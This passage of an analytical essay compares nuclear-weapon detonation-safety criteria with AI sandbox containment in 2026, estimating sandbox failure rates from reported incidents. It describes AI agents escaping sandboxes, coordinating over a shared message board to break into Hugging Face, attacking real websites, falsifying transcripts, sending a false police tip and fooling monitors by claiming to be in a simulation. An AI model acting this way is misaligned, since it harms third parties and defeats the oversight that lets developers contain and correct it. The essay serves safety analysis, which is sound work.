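| 10% | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 101 |

Adding links does little to reduce the risk from shared failures. If the same 1% of failures would defeat three subsystems together, the combined failure probability stays near one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the limit for normal environments. Making each link more reliable does help, but slowly. With 1% of failures in common, two links would meet one in a million only if each failed no more than about once in 10,000 times.

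These values of β are invented, and a laboratory would struggle to measure the real one. If each device fails once in 1,000 tests and 1% of those failures are shared, the engineers should expect one shared failure in every 100,000 tests of the pair. Assuming independence lets them avoid an impossible number of tests of one device, but checking that assumption would also take an impossible number of tests.

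A dependence can arise in an accidental drop. In the ENDS design that the Drell panel describes, one strong link needs a coded signal from an operator and the other needs the motion of a real flight, such as a particular trajectory or spin. In a drop, the motion link may close as designed. The coded link would then provide most of the remaining protection, with a failure probability of something like 1 in 1,000. The 1972 paper suggested locking the motion sensor until a separate signal released it, which helps if the accident cannot also produce that signal.

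Sandia's designers try to prevent shared failures by making the subsystems different. Brewer's methods include different materials, different types of energy, physical separation and different design teams, with other engineers assigned to search for hidden connections. Two links made of different metals are less likely to share a manufacturing flaw, and a link that needs mechanical energy should not respond to the same stray voltage as an electrical one. These are good reasons to expect β to be small, but they do not establish whether it is 1% or 0.01%. Brewer warned in a 2014 conference paper, reproduced in the slides, that it is tempting to rely too much on independence without enough technical evidence for it.

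### What tests and models contribute

Engineers at the weapons laboratories use computer models of the whole weapon and its parts to simulate mechanical, thermal and electrical damage. Weaver explains that they use physical tests to calibrate and check these models, and to study combinations of conditions that are too complex to model accurately. After production, they continue to test weapons from the stockpile for ageing and unexpected defects.

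These tests can be very informative without producing a failure rate. Suppose the engineers want to know whether a weak link will fail before a strong link in a fuel fire. They can measure the temperature at which each fails, model how heat spreads through the warhead, and burn a few test units to check the model. If the weak link fails after five minutes and the strong link after fifty, a handful of burns may be convincing, because the order would reverse only if everyone had missed some large effect. A few hundred tests that recorded only "safe" or "unsafe" might be less convincing.

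This is why the designers prefer protections that rely on basic physics and chemistry. Donnell requires a weak link to depend on an inherent property, such as a melting temperature, and the safety features to be passive, so that nothing has to switch on in an accident. To find the parts that need the strictest control in manufacture, the designers also use fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

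Sandia's safety department has its own funding and managers, separate from the designers', and can challenge any aspect of a weapon's safety from design to dismantlement. Its reviewers may find a shared cause of failure that the designers overlooked. But if they find nothing, it is hard to say how much to lower the estimated failure probability.

### What the Drell panel found

Sandia had developed ENDS by 1972, but the first weapon with it did not enter the stockpile until 1977. Weaver attributes the delay to the cost of altering nearly every weapon and to reluctance in both the military and the laboratories. At the start of 1990, only 52% of the stockpile had ENDS. Twenty-two years after Walske's letter, Drell and colleagues concluded that the other 48% did not meet the safety criteria.

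They also found that more than half of the weapons would need modification to meet the criteria, unless the government retired them. Since fewer than half lacked ENDS, some of those needing modification presumably fell short in other ways. For some weapons, the laboratories lacked the data for a credible safety analysis.

The short-range attack missile SRAM-A was the most worrying case. Its warhead lacked ENDS, and bombers carried it on alert near runways, where they could catch fire or be hit by another aircraft. People had raised concerns about the missile repeatedly since 1974. The Secretary of Defense took it off alert in June 1990, after the problem became public.

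Strong links isolate the firing circuit, which doesn't help if a fire or a crash sets off the high explosive directly. For that danger, designers depend on calculations of how the explosion would develop, and until the late 1980s their computers could handle these in only two dimensions. Three-dimensional calculations showed that the older models were inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that for some warheads the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater than people had believed. The weapons had not changed, so the earlier confidence had come partly from the models' limitations.

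The panel thought that analysts should still compare their estimates with the criteria, but that it was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that a weapon had met the one-in-a-million or one-in-a-billion criterion. It also saw nothing special about those two figures. It recommended that the government collect more data, fit ENDS to every weapon and create independent "red teams" to look for dangers that the designers had missed. The House Armed Services Committee report says that, in a dispute, the burden of proof is on those who consider a weapon safe, and that a lack of evidence that it is unsafe is not enough.

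### Was the problem solved?

In *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written for the California group Tri-Valley CAREs, Mello (1995) accused the weapons laboratories of using safety to justify more work and funding after the Cold War. Mello considered the accidental activation of firing circuits a solved problem, because the government was retiring the last weapons without ENDS. Other retirements and changes in handling had dealt with most of the panel's remaining concerns. Defense Department officials were telling Congress that the stockpile was safe, and Drell no longer thought the nuclear components were worth redesigning.

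The agreement between a critic and the officials is significant, but they had no independent evidence for the number. For the firing circuits, Mello relied on the panel's own description of two strong links at better than 1 in 1,000 each. Retiring the weapons that failed the criteria made the stockpile safer but didn't test whether the remaining weapons met the one-in-a-million target.

Weaver defends the figure by arguing that passive, fail-safe parts make a weapon's behaviour understandable even in unforeseen accidents. Weaver also cites a 2012 workshop where most of the specialists were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads. But Weaver points out in the same article that most engineers in the 1950s and 1960s believed their designs were safe, until accidents and tests showed otherwise. Expertise can also fade. The laboratories designed no new weapons between the early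 1990s and the mid-2000s, and the engineers who then worked on the W76-1 warhead had to reconstruct the reasons for earlier design choices.

The accident record cannot show whether ENDS weapons meet the one-in-a-million target, because it is almost entirely about older designs. The last accident Weaver lists was in 1980, three years after the first ENDS weapon entered the stockpile.

### A measurement or a design claim?

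The one-in-a-million figure is mainly a design claim, though some of its inputs are measurements. Engineers can measure the melting point of a weak link very accurately, and they can test how a strong link responds to heat, impact and wrong signals. The 1 in 1,000 for a whole subsystem already combines test results, analysis and judgment. Getting from there to one in a million depends on arguing that the subsystems fail independently and that the designers have not missed another path to detonation. Brewer acknowledges that a standard test programme cannot prove the numerical requirements, and that the laboratories "assert" that a weapon meets them.

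The one-in-a-million claim can still be a good one. The true probability may be far lower if the weak link always fails long before the barriers and no accident can imitate the unique signal. It may also be far higher if the argument is flawed, and we can't tell from the calculation which is the case.

Suppose that an engineer is 99% sure that the argument is sound. If it is, the chance of a detonation in an accident is one in a million, and if it isn't, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The engineer's overall probability should be

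0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-5

The result is the same as when the links share 1% of their failures. To get the overall figure down to even two in a million, the engineer would have to be 99.9% sure the argument was sound. Since Walske's criteria set no level of confidence, a laboratory can assert that a weapon meets the one-in-a-million limit without saying how sure it is.

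## What do AI developers promise about their sandboxes?

AI developers describe the controls they have installed and how quickly they will react if one fails, and they have done so in some detail since the incidents of July 2026. But they do not commit to a maximum failure rate for their sandboxes, whereas the weapons laboratories at least assert that their warheads meet a numerical limit.

### Lists of controls

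OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a new architecture for the company's research systems. High-risk code must run inside virtual machines, and two layers restrict its network access, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of computers. OpenAI assumes that a model may take over a machine or a service, possibly through a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those responsible for fixing it). The independent layers should "reduce the likelihood" that one such failure gives the model access to other systems. Even if a model took over an entire cluster, there should be "minimal, if any, paths outward." The plan gives no figure for the likelihood, before or after the changes.

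By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using network barriers to cut the entire training cluster off from the internet, and having teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to escape. It also concludes that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models.

OpenAI's October policy on training without live internet access comes closest to a requirement. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI considers it essential to be able to prevent a model's unauthorised access to the open internet at any time. Models in training now use a large indexed collection of stored web pages instead of the live internet.

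Read literally, this condition is stricter than one in a billion, because it allows no failures. But "prevent" doesn't mean absolute assurance in the Defense Department's nuclear standards either. The department backs those standards with numerical limits, and OpenAI has published no equivalent.

In its August post, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model under test try to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox, before the evaluation begins.

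The same post says that Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. Where its own sandbox tools were in use, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of an outside system. The post does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. The monitors could also have missed an escape.

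### Capability thresholds and verbal grades

The developers set thresholds for their models rather than their sandboxes. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability: High, which could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and Critical, which could open new ones. Models at either level need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Critical models need these safeguards during development as well as at release.

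In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach this level and judges its safeguards sufficient for release.

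This threshold should matter a great deal to a sandbox designer, because a sandbox is a protected system and a model that crosses the threshold is more likely to get out of any given sandbox. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, but "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify how strong they have to be. A comparable rule for warheads would require better strong links in weapons exposed to hotter fires, without stating how often the links may fail.

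Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August that OpenAI was looking to change the framework. OpenAI was still using the framework's grades in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) in which OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and says it has "strengthened containment" for internal training and evaluation.

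Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework at least provides for a "robustness target", which depends on factors such as the model's capability and how the company deploys it. The passage quoted in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how to set a target but doesn't give one.

Anthropic grades risk in words. In June 2026, it corrected an error in the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text (Anthropic, 2026). A reader can't tell whether the two grades differ by a factor of two or a thousand, or what evidence would show that "low" was the right grade.

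Anthropic also grades incidents by severity. During a partner's test, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, and Anthropic rated this "low severity". The rating is a judgment of the harm done, so it is of little use for estimating how often the same sandbox would fail again.

### Figures for other things

Some published commitments are numerical. OpenAI's technical report sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they should pause the work. The Chinese outlet IT Home (IT之家) reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

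When OpenAI replayed the July incident, its new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes.

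These targets are useful because the company can rehearse an alert as often as it likes. But they limit only how long a failure lasts, not how often failures happen, and the time limit doesn't start until a monitor notices the breach. Nuclear detonation safety has no such targets, since nobody can interrupt a detonation halfway. A higher failure rate may therefore be acceptable for a sandbox than for a warhead, if people catch most failures early. The acceptable rate depends on how much damage a model can do in half an hour, which will grow as models become more capable.

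The companies also publish failure rates for their models' behaviour. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack decoy targets instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests that imitated the original evaluation, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The card also gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of tests of the model's refusals.

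OpenAI thus knows how to report a failure rate with its uncertainty. The decoy tests even measure part of what a containment figure would need:

P(escape) = P(model tries) × P(model succeeds | it tries)

The tests estimate the chance that a model tries to escape, in a simulated setting and without the usual safeguards. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on the strength of the sandbox. Even a low chance of trying offers limited reassurance, because a model may behave differently outside the test. OpenAI warns in the system card that, for its alignment tests in general, observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

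Anthropic reports a similar figure in its assessment of Mythos 5.1, where certain unwanted actions that the model took to complete a user's task occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A rate just under that limit would allow almost 100 such actions in a million completions. The exposure unit is one monitored completion (a single response from the model), and the conditions are those of whatever use Anthropic was monitoring. Confidence in the figure depends on how many such actions the monitors missed. This isn't a containment failure rate either, because the actions may not have involved a boundary.

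### What the rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, comes closest to calling for numbers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that it explicitly calls on signatories to model systemic risks. Signatories are expected to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but the estimates can be qualitative. Each developer also defines the level of risk it will accept, mainly in terms of its models' capabilities. Developers can include a failure rate for their sandboxes, but they don't have to.

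California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, but it sets no acceptable probability for such an event. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so a sandbox failure that harmed only computers might not qualify.

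New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on published frameworks and incident reports, and the Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028. Under such laws, a developer would include a containment failure rate in its framework only if it chose to. An auditor could confirm that a company had installed the "stronger isolation" it promised, but would have no failure-rate limit to check it against.

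### How other industries treat software

In civil aviation, regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is likely over the life of all aircraft of one type. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) expresses this as a probability below 10^-9 per hour. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour gives about a 6% chance of at least one failure.

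The number is the same as in the Walske criteria, but it is a much looser limit because it applies per hour. A warhead with a 10^-9 chance of detonating each hour would have about a 1 in 3,800 chance of detonating over thirty years, some 260,000 times what the Walske criteria allowed.

The aviation limit applies to failures of the aircraft. Regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, and they consider software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a program gets a level from A to E based on how badly its failure would affect the aircraft. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At level A, their tests must show that every condition in every decision can independently change that decision's result. Under the standard, a level is not a failure rate, and engineers may not use it as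 one when they calculate the risk to the aircraft. When they show that an aircraft meets the 10^-9 limit, they therefore assume that the software does what it should.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that this has worked well. They know of no modern aircraft accident caused by software departing from its specification. The problems have come from the specification itself, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the danger from a single faulty sensor. A sandbox can likewise enforce all its network rules correctly and still let a model out, because one rule allows access to a service that has its own route to the internet.

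IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical bands for the likelihood of failure, called safety integrity levels. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce the bands for systems that act only when needed, such as emergency shutdown systems. The standard has a separate scale for systems that work continuously.

| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour, if continuous |
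|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

The strictest band goes down only to a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per demand, ten times Walske's limit for an accident. The numbers apply to the whole safety function, and engineers calculate them mainly from random hardware failures. Software doesn't wear out, and its bugs are present from the start, so the standard mostly prescribes software development techniques, which become more demanding at higher levels.

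Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating secure products, has seven assurance levels. A higher level means the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, up to a formally verified design at the top, but it doesn't correspond to a particular rate of successful attacks. The scheme also grades the strength of attacker that a product can resist, using factors such as the attacker's expertise, equipment and time. These grades are closer to what a sandbox designer needs, although they were designed for human attackers.

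So the lack of a failure probability is normal for software. AI sandboxes are unusual in having neither a numerical limit for the larger system nor an external standard that ties the rigour of the engineering to the consequences of failure. An AI developer can decide for itself how thoroughly to test a sandbox, whereas an aircraft maker that wants to do less testing on a flight control program has to persuade a regulator that a failure of the program would have less serious consequences.

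### Safety cases

One attempt to fill this gap is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The developer must argue about outcomes, not just list tests and controls. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) add that reviewers should presume the system unsafe unless the argument convinces them, much as the House Armed Services Committee wanted for warheads.

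Buhl and colleagues' paper includes a safety case that is only a sketch but is more complete than anything the developers have published. It requires the probability that the AI system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people to stay below 10^-7 per year. This limit covers the deployed system as a whole. The conditions include who can use the model, which safeguards are in place and how much its capabilities may improve before someone has to write a new case. The developer must also explain its confidence in each claim.

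A limit like this could be worked down to a single sandbox, as the military did in the 1950s when it turned national accident rates into requirements for one weapon:

p = R / (n × h)

Here R is the permitted yearly probability of the disaster, n is the number of evaluation runs per year, and h is the chance that a containment failure leads to the disaster. With 100,000 runs and h at one in a million, p, the acceptable chance of a containment failure, is one in a million per run. If h is one in a thousand, p falls to one in a billion, and if h is one in a billion, p rises to one in a thousand. This also assumes that containment failures can account for all of R, leaving no allowance for misuse or any other cause.

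OpenAI says it has now introduced safety cases. In September it described them as "an aspirational north star", quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI doubted that they could be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

Some safety engineers doubt that AI safety cases deserve the name. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that many developers start writing them when a model is ready for release and rely mainly on tests having found no problem. In aerospace, the argument begins with the design. An engine is safe because of the choices its engineers made over many years, and passing tests is only part of the evidence. A developer taking this approach to a sandbox would explain, before running a model inside it, why each permitted connection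 exists and what happens if the service behind it fails.

Khlaaf and Myers West object to Google DeepMind's wording for a different reason. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a limit, but DeepMind would use one to help set the limit. A developer that used the same document for both could choose whatever limit its evidence supports. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues avoids this problem because its limit comes first.

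### Would a number help?

Touzet and colleagues argue that regulators should set limits on risk in advance and compare developers' estimates with them. They point out that a capability score doesn't measure risk. The score is only one input to an estimate of likelihood and harm, because a model that can break into hardened systems is much more dangerous in a weak sandbox than in a strong one. Without such an estimate, it is hard to decide whether another layer of isolation is worth a month's delay. A numerical limit also lets outsiders say that a system has failed. The Drell panel could find that nearly half of the US stockpile didn't meet the safety criteria, but nobody could make a similar finding about safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk.

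The usual reply is that a number would give false precision. The heads of the weapons laboratories made this complaint in 1959 about a reliability figure they had no practical way to test, and AI developers have stronger grounds for it. Nobody knows h in the formula above to within a factor of a thousand, and the permitted failure rate is uncertain by the same factor. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers have to test AI models from the outside because they don't understand how the models work, and that methods such as red-teaming therefore give "very low confidence". The sandboxes also keep changing, so a measured failure rate might be out of date within months. InfoCom cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who said that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the company's training environments.

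Touzet and colleagues accept that quantitative estimates are not always feasible or appropriate, and want developers to keep revising them as evidence comes in. The objection is also weaker than it seems, because if nobody knows h to within a factor of a thousand, a company that calls its safeguards sufficient is relying on the same unknown quantity, only less openly. The uncertainty is a good reason to publish a wide range instead of a single figure. It would be decisive against a numerical limit only if officials were likely to ignore the range and treat its middle as fact, which does happen.

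Some useful requirements need no probability. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic rules. In civil aviation, for example, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. A similar rule for sandboxes would be that no single flaw or misconfiguration may give a model access to the internet. An auditor could check this by assuming that each layer fails in turn and seeing whether the remaining layers still block access. Anthropic's earlier arrangement would not have passed this test, because it had one main layer. OpenAI's new design is meant to satisfy a very similar rule, though the company hasn't made it a binding limit. The rule would not cover common-cause failures unless the auditor looked for those too.

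Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using the prospect of an arms race with China to replace the risk standards of the nuclear age with weaker ones of their own. Their main precedent is the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year and a design target of one per 100 million. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and society should decide which ones to accept.

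No numerical limit ever applied to sandboxes, so it is wrong to say that their safety standard has been lowered. Starr's figures were for the public's risk of death from nuclear power. The claim of lowered standards is stronger for military systems, the paper's main subject, because the Pentagon already has a safety standard with thresholds for acceptable risk. If a developer persuades the Pentagon to judge a model by general capability tests instead, that standard has been lowered.

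Their account of democratic deliberation also fits reactors better than warheads, since the public had no say in Walske's limits. But the laboratories that designed the warheads did not choose those limits. OpenAI, by contrast, decides whether its own combined protections are sufficient, and its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review the decision.

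## How often did sandboxes fail in 2026?

In 2026, AI developers and their outside reviewers published some of the counts needed to estimate how often sandboxes fail. The estimated rate ranges from a few per cent of runs to one transcript in 120 million, depending on what one counts and what one divides by.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit known software flaws. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. On 8 July agents got past the network boundary, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July, four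 days after Hugging Face had announced it.

The boundary had already failed on 26 May, when agents reached the internet. An internal team noticed some forbidden access at about that time. On 26 June agents took administrator control of an internal service that the sandboxes shared. A monitoring alert led responders to the evaluation the next day, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. On 19 July agents took over parts of the company's research infrastructure, in activity that OpenAI treats as separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

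This could count as one incident or as at least four containment failures in eight weeks. The expected number of failures per year of OpenAI's testing is well above one, even if the rate per run is very small.

The best figures for individual runs are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher wrote after six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The Decoder cites Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 automated actions. The numerator of a failure rate could therefore be one attack, 700 agents or 17,600 actions.

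OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments but withheld the exact number. The attackers would have made up 3.5% of 20,000 runs, or 0.8% of 90,000. Neither percentage is a fair estimate for an ordinary week, because both cover a single week of testing that investigators chose because something had gone wrong in it.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's July review has an exact denominator. Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents:

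3 / 141,006 = 1 in 47,002

With only three incidents, chance has a large effect on the estimated rate. The usual way to account for this is to assume that incidents are independent, rare and equally likely in every run, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the true average were 0.62 incidents per 141,006 runs, three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 8.77, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. These averages are the ends of the 95% confidence interval. Dividing them by the number of runs gives about 4 × 10^-6 to 6 × 10^-5 incidents per run, or 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000.

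One of the three incidents consisted of four runs that all attacked the same company. Counting runs instead of incidents gives six in 141,006, or 1 in 23,501.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subordinate agents. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

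| Counted | Divided by | Rate | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,002 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,501 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000 |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million transcripts | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 8.4 million to 1 in 900,000 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 441 million to 1 in 47 million |

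The rate falls by a factor of about 2,500 from the first row to the last, even though Anthropic had found one more incident and the sandboxes were the same. Searching more transcripts helps find missed incidents, but the number searched is a poor denominator for the failure rate, because many of the added transcripts came from work in which this kind of failure was very unlikely.

The last rate, about 8 × 10^-9 per transcript, can't be compared directly with the similar-looking nuclear limit of one in a billion for normal environments. The nuclear limit covers a weapon's lifetime, while a transcript records one piece of work by one model. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts contained four incidents, whereas the expected number of detonations in a whole stockpile at the nuclear limit is only a few millionths.

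Anthropic's numerator also leaves out some containment failures. It counts only cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to somebody's real systems, so it would not include a model that reached the internet through the same open connection and did no damage. The rate of containment failures must therefore be at least as high as the rates in the table, and may be much higher.

### Runs that share a fault

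The Poisson interval assumes that the runs are independent trials, but these were not. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic traces the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. That connection was open for every run in the affected environments. Although thousands more runs there would have provided more evidence of how the models behave, they would not have helped estimate how often people misconfigure an environment.

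Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If n runs fall into groups of m, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a group go together (from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely), the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose the 141,006 runs came from 100 environments of equal size, so m is about 1,410. Anthropic has not published the real number of environments. The connection is either open for every run in an environment or closed for every run, so ρ is 1 and n_eff is only 100. Even if ρ were as low as 0.01, n_eff would be about 9,300. If one of the 100 environments were faulty, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.03% to 5%.

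The OpenAI agents depended on each other more directly. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that over 90% of them quickly joined in. An agent's chance of attacking Hugging Face therefore depended heavily on what the others were doing, so the 700 attackers are closer to one independent event than to 700.

The runs also weren't equally risky. OpenAI found that an agent was more likely to join the message board the longer it was allowed to work, and the harmful Anthropic runs were long, with 10 to 34 hours of activity. A rate per run counts a ten-minute test and a thirty-hour one as equal exposure. A rate per hour would be somewhat fairer, though it still wouldn't account for differences between tasks.

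### Failures that nobody counted

Anthropic's first search found three of the four known incidents. If a search finds a fraction s of the incidents, the expected true number is the number found divided by s. At s = 0.5, the four known incidents would imply an expected total of eight.

The overlap between two searches can give a rough estimate of s. Ecologists use the same method to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Here the first search found three incidents, the wide search found four, and three were in both, so the estimated total is

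3 × 4 / 3 = 4

which would mean that none is missing. But the method requires the searches to be independent. AI agents read the transcripts both times, and Anthropic designed the second search after it knew what the incidents looked like. An incident of a kind that AI reviewers tend to misread could escape both.

There is evidence that monitors misread some transcripts. When Anthropic tested one of its regular monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor came to the same conclusion. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. METR had a related problem at OpenAI, where agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although all the cases it found were small, obvious experiments.

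Victims don't reliably notice sandbox failures. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed nothing.

A count of zero incidents means little without the number of runs. METR (2026) wrote in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but did not give the number of runs. With zero incidents, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 1 in 333 after 1,000 independent runs and about 1 in 33,000 after 100,000.

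Later disclosures are hard to add to the tally. Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* describes a model that got out of a training environment without internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI discovered this only afterwards. The incident may well be the September failure, which came from a misconfiguration and was flagged by monitors within 15 minutes. If so, someone working from press reports could easily count it twice, as an escape and as an open path.

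In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had tried to break into or interfere with American government websites during evaluations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, told to perform example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. OpenAI had admitted to similar meddling in September. At least some of these tests used live websites by design, so those shouldn't be counted as containment failures. But the incidents show that a tally depends heavily on how severe an incident must be for reviewers to count it.

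### A misconfiguration as an abnormal environment

The nuclear accident limit leaves out the chance of the accident. For a sandbox, a misconfiguration plays the part of the accident, since it is an unplanned condition in which the boundary no longer protects as designed. The risk splits in the same way:

P(harm) = P(boundary open) × P(model acts harmfully outside | boundary open)

Anthropic's figure of 1 in 23,501 is an estimate of the left-hand side. Calculating the last term would require the number of runs in which the connection was open. If there were 60 such runs, the models acted harmfully in 10% of them, and if there were 6,000, they did so in 0.1%. A developer needs this conditional rate to count its models' good behaviour as a layer of defence.

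UK AISI came closest to measuring a failure rate on the real internet, though not on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which the testers deliberately left internet access on. In ten of these runs (8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, so the 8% is a rate of harmful attempts.

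The rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten cases, and its rate was 21% over 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had one case in 35 runs, and the other five models had none in a combined 44 runs. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Anthropic's 82% figure for Mythos 5 comes from simulations, not replays of the real incidents. Anthropic built a misconfigured task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and placed it on a realistic simulated internet. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour, so Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. In every harmful run,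 the model also expressed the correct belief that the situation was at least partly fake. The 82% is useful for comparing Mythos 5 with other models, but I can't justify multiplying it by the chance of a misconfiguration.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the real incidents. In one, an internal research model recognised that its target was a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The original outcome may have been lucky, much as the surviving switch at Goldsboro was.

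The abnormal environment often combines an open connection with a task that the model can't complete. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the others. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model had made no progress on its intended target before it turned to real ones. A developer that tested open connections only with solvable tasks could be falsely reassured because it had missed the dangerous combination, as the designers of the weapons at Bunker Hill had missed extreme cold followed by fire.

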